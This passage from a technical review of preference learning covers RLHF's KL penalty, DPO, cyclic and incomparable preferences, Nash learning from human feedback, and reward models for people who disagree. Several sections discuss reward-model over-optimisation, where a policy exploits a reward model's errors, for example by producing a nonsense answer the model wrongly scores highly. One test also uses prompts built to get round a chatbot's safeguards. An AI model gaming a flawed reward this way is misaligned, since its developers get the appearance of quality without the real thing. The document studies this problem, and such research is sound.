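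The important difference is that the Darmstadt method limits how much the policy changes in each round, while RLHF limits how far it ends up from where it began. Suppose two options start out equally likely and their values differ by $\eta$ (Darmstadt) or $\beta$ (RLHF). Both formulas raise the better option's probability from 0.5 to 0.73. The Darmstadt method then starts the next round from that result, so if the values and $\eta$ stay the same, the probability reaches 0.88 after two rounds and 0.99 after five. In RLHF the reference doesn't move, so the optimal probability stays at 0.73 however long training lasts.

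Wirth and colleagues wanted the policy to stay varied enough to produce informative comparisons, and each round's comparison could correct the utility. They had no reason to hold the robot near its first, random behaviour. A language model's starting policy, by contrast, already writes fluent text, and the reward model is most reliable for answers like the ones that policy produces. Zhu and colleagues interpret a penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a form of pessimism about answers that the comparisons hardly cover.

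A KL penalty protects less than a hard limit on the KL divergence if the reward model can be wildly wrong. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular nonsense answer one time in a million, every other answer scores 0, and $\beta = 1$. If the reward model mistakenly gives the nonsense a score of 10, the best policy produces it about 2% of the time. With a score of 20, that rises to 99.8%. Under a hard limit of 1, the nonsense could make up at most about 10% of answers, whatever its score. The lack of a bound on a network's errors therefore matters even with a KL penalty.

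According to Lambert, a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model was still the most popular safeguard in RLHF in 2026. The reference is usually the model from before reinforcement learning, though some developers use a later checkpoint. PPO also discourages large steps away from a recent policy, so a system trained with PPO and a KL penalty has both kinds of limit.

The evidence that the fixed reference prevents over-optimisation is weak. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score at a given distance from the reference was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. PPO's built-in constraint on policy changes seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers couldn't explain why. But Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues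 warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings, which could account for the disagreement.

### Direct preference optimisation

The RLHF formula gives the best policy for a given reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reads it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x).$$

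Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta\ln Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, leaves

$$d = \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-d}\right).$$

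This is the usual logistic loss on a utility difference. The method is possible because comparisons can't determine a constant added to the scores of all answers to the same prompt.

If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, then $d = \beta\ln 4$. With $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that people choose the preferred answer 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change gives only 53%, so the policy must change much more to fit confident preferences.

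DPO therefore still has a utility, but it is not separate from the policy. The utility of an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to write it. Lambert stresses that DPO fits a reward model at its core, although the 2017 survey's terms would seem to make it a method that learns a policy directly. INRIA's robot used its fitted utility to search for a better policy between comparisons. DPO has no such stage, because fitting the utility already produces the policy.

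Solving Darmstadt's formula in the same way would give the Q-value in terms of $p$ and $q$, with $V(s)$ in the role of $\beta\ln Z(x)$. But DPO relies on a fixed reference, whereas $q$ changes every round, so Q-values from different rounds would refer to different starting points.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that DPO and similar methods follow the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

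One reason is that the loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, $d$ still rises by $\beta\ln 5$, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Lambert reports that both probabilities usually fall during DPO training. The derivation assumes that the policy matches the formula for every possible answer, but the data constrain it only on the answers people saw.

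Several studies have found that reinforcement learning does slightly better than DPO, though developers still use DPO widely because it is simpler. Online versions of DPO narrow the gap by generating new answers from the current policy during training. These answers then have to be judged, and one such method, discriminator-guided DPO, uses a separate reward model to do this.

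## What if no single score fits the preferences?

A score puts behaviours in order, so it can't represent preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot prefers run X to run Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Then $U(X) > U(Y) > U(Z) > U(X)$, which is impossible whether $U$ is a weighted sum or a neural network. The Bradley–Terry model fails for the same reason, because the three differences in score always cancel:

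$$\big(U(X)-U(Y)\big) + \big(U(Y)-U(Z)\big) + \big(U(Z)-U(X)\big) = 0.$$

If the owner gives each of these answers two times out of three, each difference in score should be $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the three differences should sum to 2.08. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three runs the same score and predicts 50% every time, even with more comparisons or a larger network.

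A cycle can arise if the owner picks whichever run is better on two of three criteria:

| Run | Area cleaned | Collisions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 m² | 3 | 65 dB |
| Y | 9 m² | 1 | 70 dB |
| Z | 8 m² | 2 | 60 dB |

X beats Y on area and noise, Y beats Z on area and collisions, and Z beats X on collisions and noise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly explains cycles in human preferences as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.

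The table also produces a cycle if three housemates vote on every pair of runs, each judging by a different column alone. Each housemate ranks the runs consistently, but two out of three prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is Condorcet's voting paradox. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in language models' preferences may similarly come from a mixture of several consistent rankings inside one model. Its statistical model combines several Bradley–Terry rankings and allows for random answers. On synthetic data, the fitting procedure recovered up to four rankings reliably but did worse with five.

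The remedy for a cycle depends on its source. A separate score for each housemate would fit every answer, but no score can fit all of the single owner's answers, because they form a cycle by themselves.

### Options that can't be compared

Sometimes a person can't rank two options. One cancer treatment may leave a smaller tumour while another is less toxic, and a doctor may decline to say which is better. This differs from a tie, because if the treatments were equally good, making one slightly less toxic would make it better, but the doctor might still be unable to choose. A single score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. The 2017 method let people click "can't tell" and discarded those pairs, but its reward model still scored both clips.

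Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore required only a partial order, in which some pairs of trajectories have no ranking. They consider one policy at least as good as another if, for every trajectory $\tau$, it is at least as likely to produce a trajectory at least as good as $\tau$. Some policies are then incomparable too, so there may be several best policies.

### Classifiers that vote

For their algorithm, Fürnkranz and colleagues learned which of two actions is better in a given state. Each round has four steps:

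1. In a sample of states, try every action several times, following the current policy afterwards.
2. Record a preference between two actions if their results differ significantly.
3. Train a separate classifier for each pair of actions to predict the better one from the state.
4. In a new state, let each classifier divide one vote between its two actions, and take the action with the most votes.

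Four actions need 6 classifiers, one for each pair, and 17 actions need 136. The classifiers can represent a cycle because nothing forces their predictions to agree, but the policy still has to choose an action. If three actions form a cycle in which each beats the next with a predicted probability of 60%, each gets 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 vote, so they tie.

The first case study used two standard problems with ordinary numerical rewards, balancing a pendulum and driving a car out of a valley. An older method trained one classifier to predict the best action and ignored any state where no action was significantly better than all the others. The pairwise method could use a state if any two actions differed. The table gives the share of sampled states each method could learn from.

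| Task | Actions | Best action only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions rose to 17, the older method found a good policy less often, while the pairwise method's success rate hardly changed. A third version trained pairwise classifiers only on comparisons with the best action, and its success rate fell like the older method's. The pairwise method's advantage therefore came from the comparisons among the other actions.

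The second study returned to the simulated cancer treatment, for which earlier researchers had given a patient's death a reward of −60. INRIA's test on a similar problem added tumour size and toxicity together, which fixes their relative weight. Fürnkranz and colleagues avoided both numbers. They preferred treatments the patient survived to fatal ones, and left two fatal treatments unranked. If the patient survived both treatments, they preferred one only if it was no worse on either peak toxicity or final tumour size, and better on at least one.

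The policy was trained on 1,000 simulated patients, with four possible monthly doses, and tested on 200 new ones. No random mixture of the four fixed doses could do as well as the learned policy on both measures. The learned policy also ranked significantly better on death rate than fixed or random dosing.

This shows that an agent can learn a sensible policy without a complete ranking, but the method needed far more comparisons than a person could make. For each state, the program compared 60 pairs of simulated treatments, ten for each of the six pairs of doses. The method also needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state.

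In 2013 and 2014, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and colleagues ranked whole policies instead. A policy ranks higher the more often its trajectories win their comparisons. But every new policy needs its own comparisons, because the method has no function that connects the behaviour people judged to behaviour they haven't seen. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) lists this work among its forerunners.

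Comparing policies by counting wins can create a cycle even when a single score ranks all the trajectories. Suppose three policies each produce three equally likely trajectories. The first policy's trajectories score 2, 4 and 9, the second's 1, 6 and 8, and the third's 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. Yet all three average 5 points. A designer therefore has to choose whether to favour policies that win more often or policies that score higher on average.

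### Predicting the winner for language models

Recent work on language models has revived the preference relation model. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this research to Wang and colleagues, who in 2023 treated learning from preferences as a game in which two policies each try to propose the trajectory the person will prefer.

Munos and colleagues train a network that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With no score to maximise, they look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

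$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. For the housemates' cycle, it chooses each of the three runs a third of the time.

In an example by Munos and colleagues, three groups of people have preferences that together form a cycle among three answers. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, one answer gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than the others, and a policy that maximises the score gives only that answer. The equilibrium policy gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A small change in the size of the groups could make the score-maximising policy switch to another answer, but it would barely change the equilibrium policy.

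Munos and colleagues also expect a preference model to depend less on which answers people compared. When preferences form a cycle, the best-fitting scores change with how often each pair appears in the data, but the probability that people prefer X to Y does not.

The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model as the judge. During training, the policy competed against a mixture of itself and its starting version. The best of six mixtures beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, and the worst beat it 28.4% of the time. The researchers caution that the two approaches used different learned models of preference, and they don't claim that theirs is better.

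#### Vectors in place of scores

A network that reads answers in pairs has to evaluate every pair separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by giving each answer a vector. In the simplest version of their general preference model, the vector has two numbers, $(a, b)$, and the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is the logistic function of

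$$s_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

If $b$ is 1 for every answer, $s$ becomes $a_i - a_j$, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But if three answers have vectors of length one spaced 120° apart, each answer beats the next in a cycle, with $s = 0.87$, or a probability of 70%. Vectors with more dimensions can represent more complicated patterns.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that such a model can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Their hybrid adds an ordinary score, $r$, so that the first part ranks the answers and the second allows for cycles:

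$$s_{ij} = \big(r_i - r_j\big) + \text{cyclic part}.$$

Zhang and colleagues compared their model's accuracy with a Bradley–Terry model's on artificial cycles and on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In both tables, they give their model's accuracy at the best vector length they tried.

| Test | Model size | Bradley–Terry | General preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cycles | 2 billion | 50–63% | 100% |
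| RewardBench | 2 billion | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| RewardBench | 8 billion | 90.6% | 91.9% |

Huang and colleagues compared all three types of model on RewardBench 2.

| Model size | Bradley–Terry | General preference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| 8 billion | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The experiments with artificial cycles confirm the theory. Huang and colleagues also constructed preferences in which one answer beat every member of a cycle, and there the hybrid learned faster than the general preference model and ended up more accurate. But Zhang and colleagues built their cycles by using a different criterion for each comparison, and neither test shows how common cycles are in human answers. Nor do the benchmarks, since a single score could put the correct answer first in most RewardBench 2 questions.

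At 8 billion parameters, the hybrid's advantage of less than one point is also too small to show that cycles matter. Removing one design constraint from a version with longer vectors raised accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%, so design details affect the result about as much as the cyclic part does. In the 2-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues found that the part meant to capture cycles may also have captured some of the ordinary ranking.

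The results of training policies are similarly mixed. In twelve comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model judges answers, policies trained with Zhang's model always had a higher win rate than those trained with Bradley–Terry. But they also always wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they were ahead in only two comparisons. Huang and colleagues report a clearer gain on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where their full method won 46.8% of comparisons and the Bradley–Terry version won 40.9%. Their method also changed the training algorithm, so the gain can't all be attributed to the preference model.

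### One score for people who disagree

Most preference data for language models comes from many people, and the reward model doesn't know who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single Bradley–Terry score learns from such data. With unlimited comparisons of random pairs, it ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating the other options:

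$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options. The Borda count is an old voting rule, so training a reward model amounts to holding an election. One known weakness of the rule is that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then adds 1.2 points of value on average. But answers that mention it lose four out of five comparisons, so their Bradley–Terry score is 1.4 lower than the score of answers that leave it out.

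No other way of fitting a score to the comparisons could reliably correct this. If the grant were worth only 1 point to the low-income students, they would give the same answers, but mentioning it would lower the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons from people with different preferences don't generally contain enough information to rank options by average utility. They also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always desirable, since it could favour a small group with extreme views.

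Anonymous comparisons can hide systematic disagreement between people. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone answered at random. Rankings of all three answers would reveal the difference, because Y would always come second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a general finding by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify the different types of people, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

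Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data, such as the labeller's identity or instructions, affects the judgement. They tested this on a dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of tests with prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its distribution cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Learning the distributions didn't help by itself, since the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time without this cautious choice of score.

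### Separate weights for each person

Another approach is to record who gave each answer and learn a utility for each person. Training a whole network per person would take far too many comparisons. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, share most of the network and give each person $h$ a separate list of weights:

$$r_h(x, y) = w_h^\top \phi(x, y).$$

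A reward network's last layer works as a linear utility on learned features, and here each person gets their own last layer. Training on many people's comparisons produces the shared features $\phi$. For a new person, the algorithm keeps $\phi$ fixed and fits only that person's weights $w_h$ by logistic regression, as it could for a linear utility with chosen features.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The network had to learn useful features. With 32 learned features and only ten comparisons from each new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's preferences correctly. As in the early robot experiments, there were more weights to estimate than comparisons.

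The shared features had to come from data that identified the raters. When Barreto and colleagues instead fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, this did no better than a single score for everyone, apparently because training on the average opinion hadn't preserved the distinctions on which people differed.

These simulated users were built to follow a weighted sum, which favours the method. In a more realistic test, existing reward models stood in for people, and each new "person" supplied 50 comparisons. Personal weights matched or beat a single score in most cases, but the researchers had removed the examples on which nearly all the reward models agreed. Neither test measured how well the method predicts real individuals' preferences.

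Their theory also has a practical consequence for collecting data. With $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons, the gap between a model's average loss on the data and its loss on the whole population shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the loss varies between one person's answers and $V_{\text{between}}$ how much it varies between people. More answers from the same raters reduce only the first part. For a fixed number of comparisons, the formula favours asking as many people as possible, although learning a rater's personal weights takes more than one answer.

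### The case for keeping one score

A single score is a good choice when people mostly agree. Barreto and colleagues show that, in that case, a model that allows for personal differences generally needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even when people differ, a single score can rank options by average utility if the differences behave like random noise that affects every option in the same way.

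The evidence that real preferences contain cycles is also weaker than the argument that they could. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences. At 8 billion parameters, the plain Bradley–Terry model did as well on RewardBench 2 as the general preference model. A single score also works with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it always identifies a best answer among those it has scored. A cycle has no best answer, so even a more accurate model of the preferences needs some other rule to choose one.

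Personal weights don't remove the need for such a rule when people share the result. Three housemates can each have a utility function, but the robot can clean their floor in only one way at a time. If it maximises the average of their utilities, it uses

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(w_1 + w_2 + w_3\right)^\top \psi(\tau),$$

which is a single linear utility again. Unlike a score fitted to anonymous votes, this one makes the compromise explicit, and the housemates could agree to change it. They would still have to decide how one person's points compare with another's, because their comparisons of runs can't settle that.
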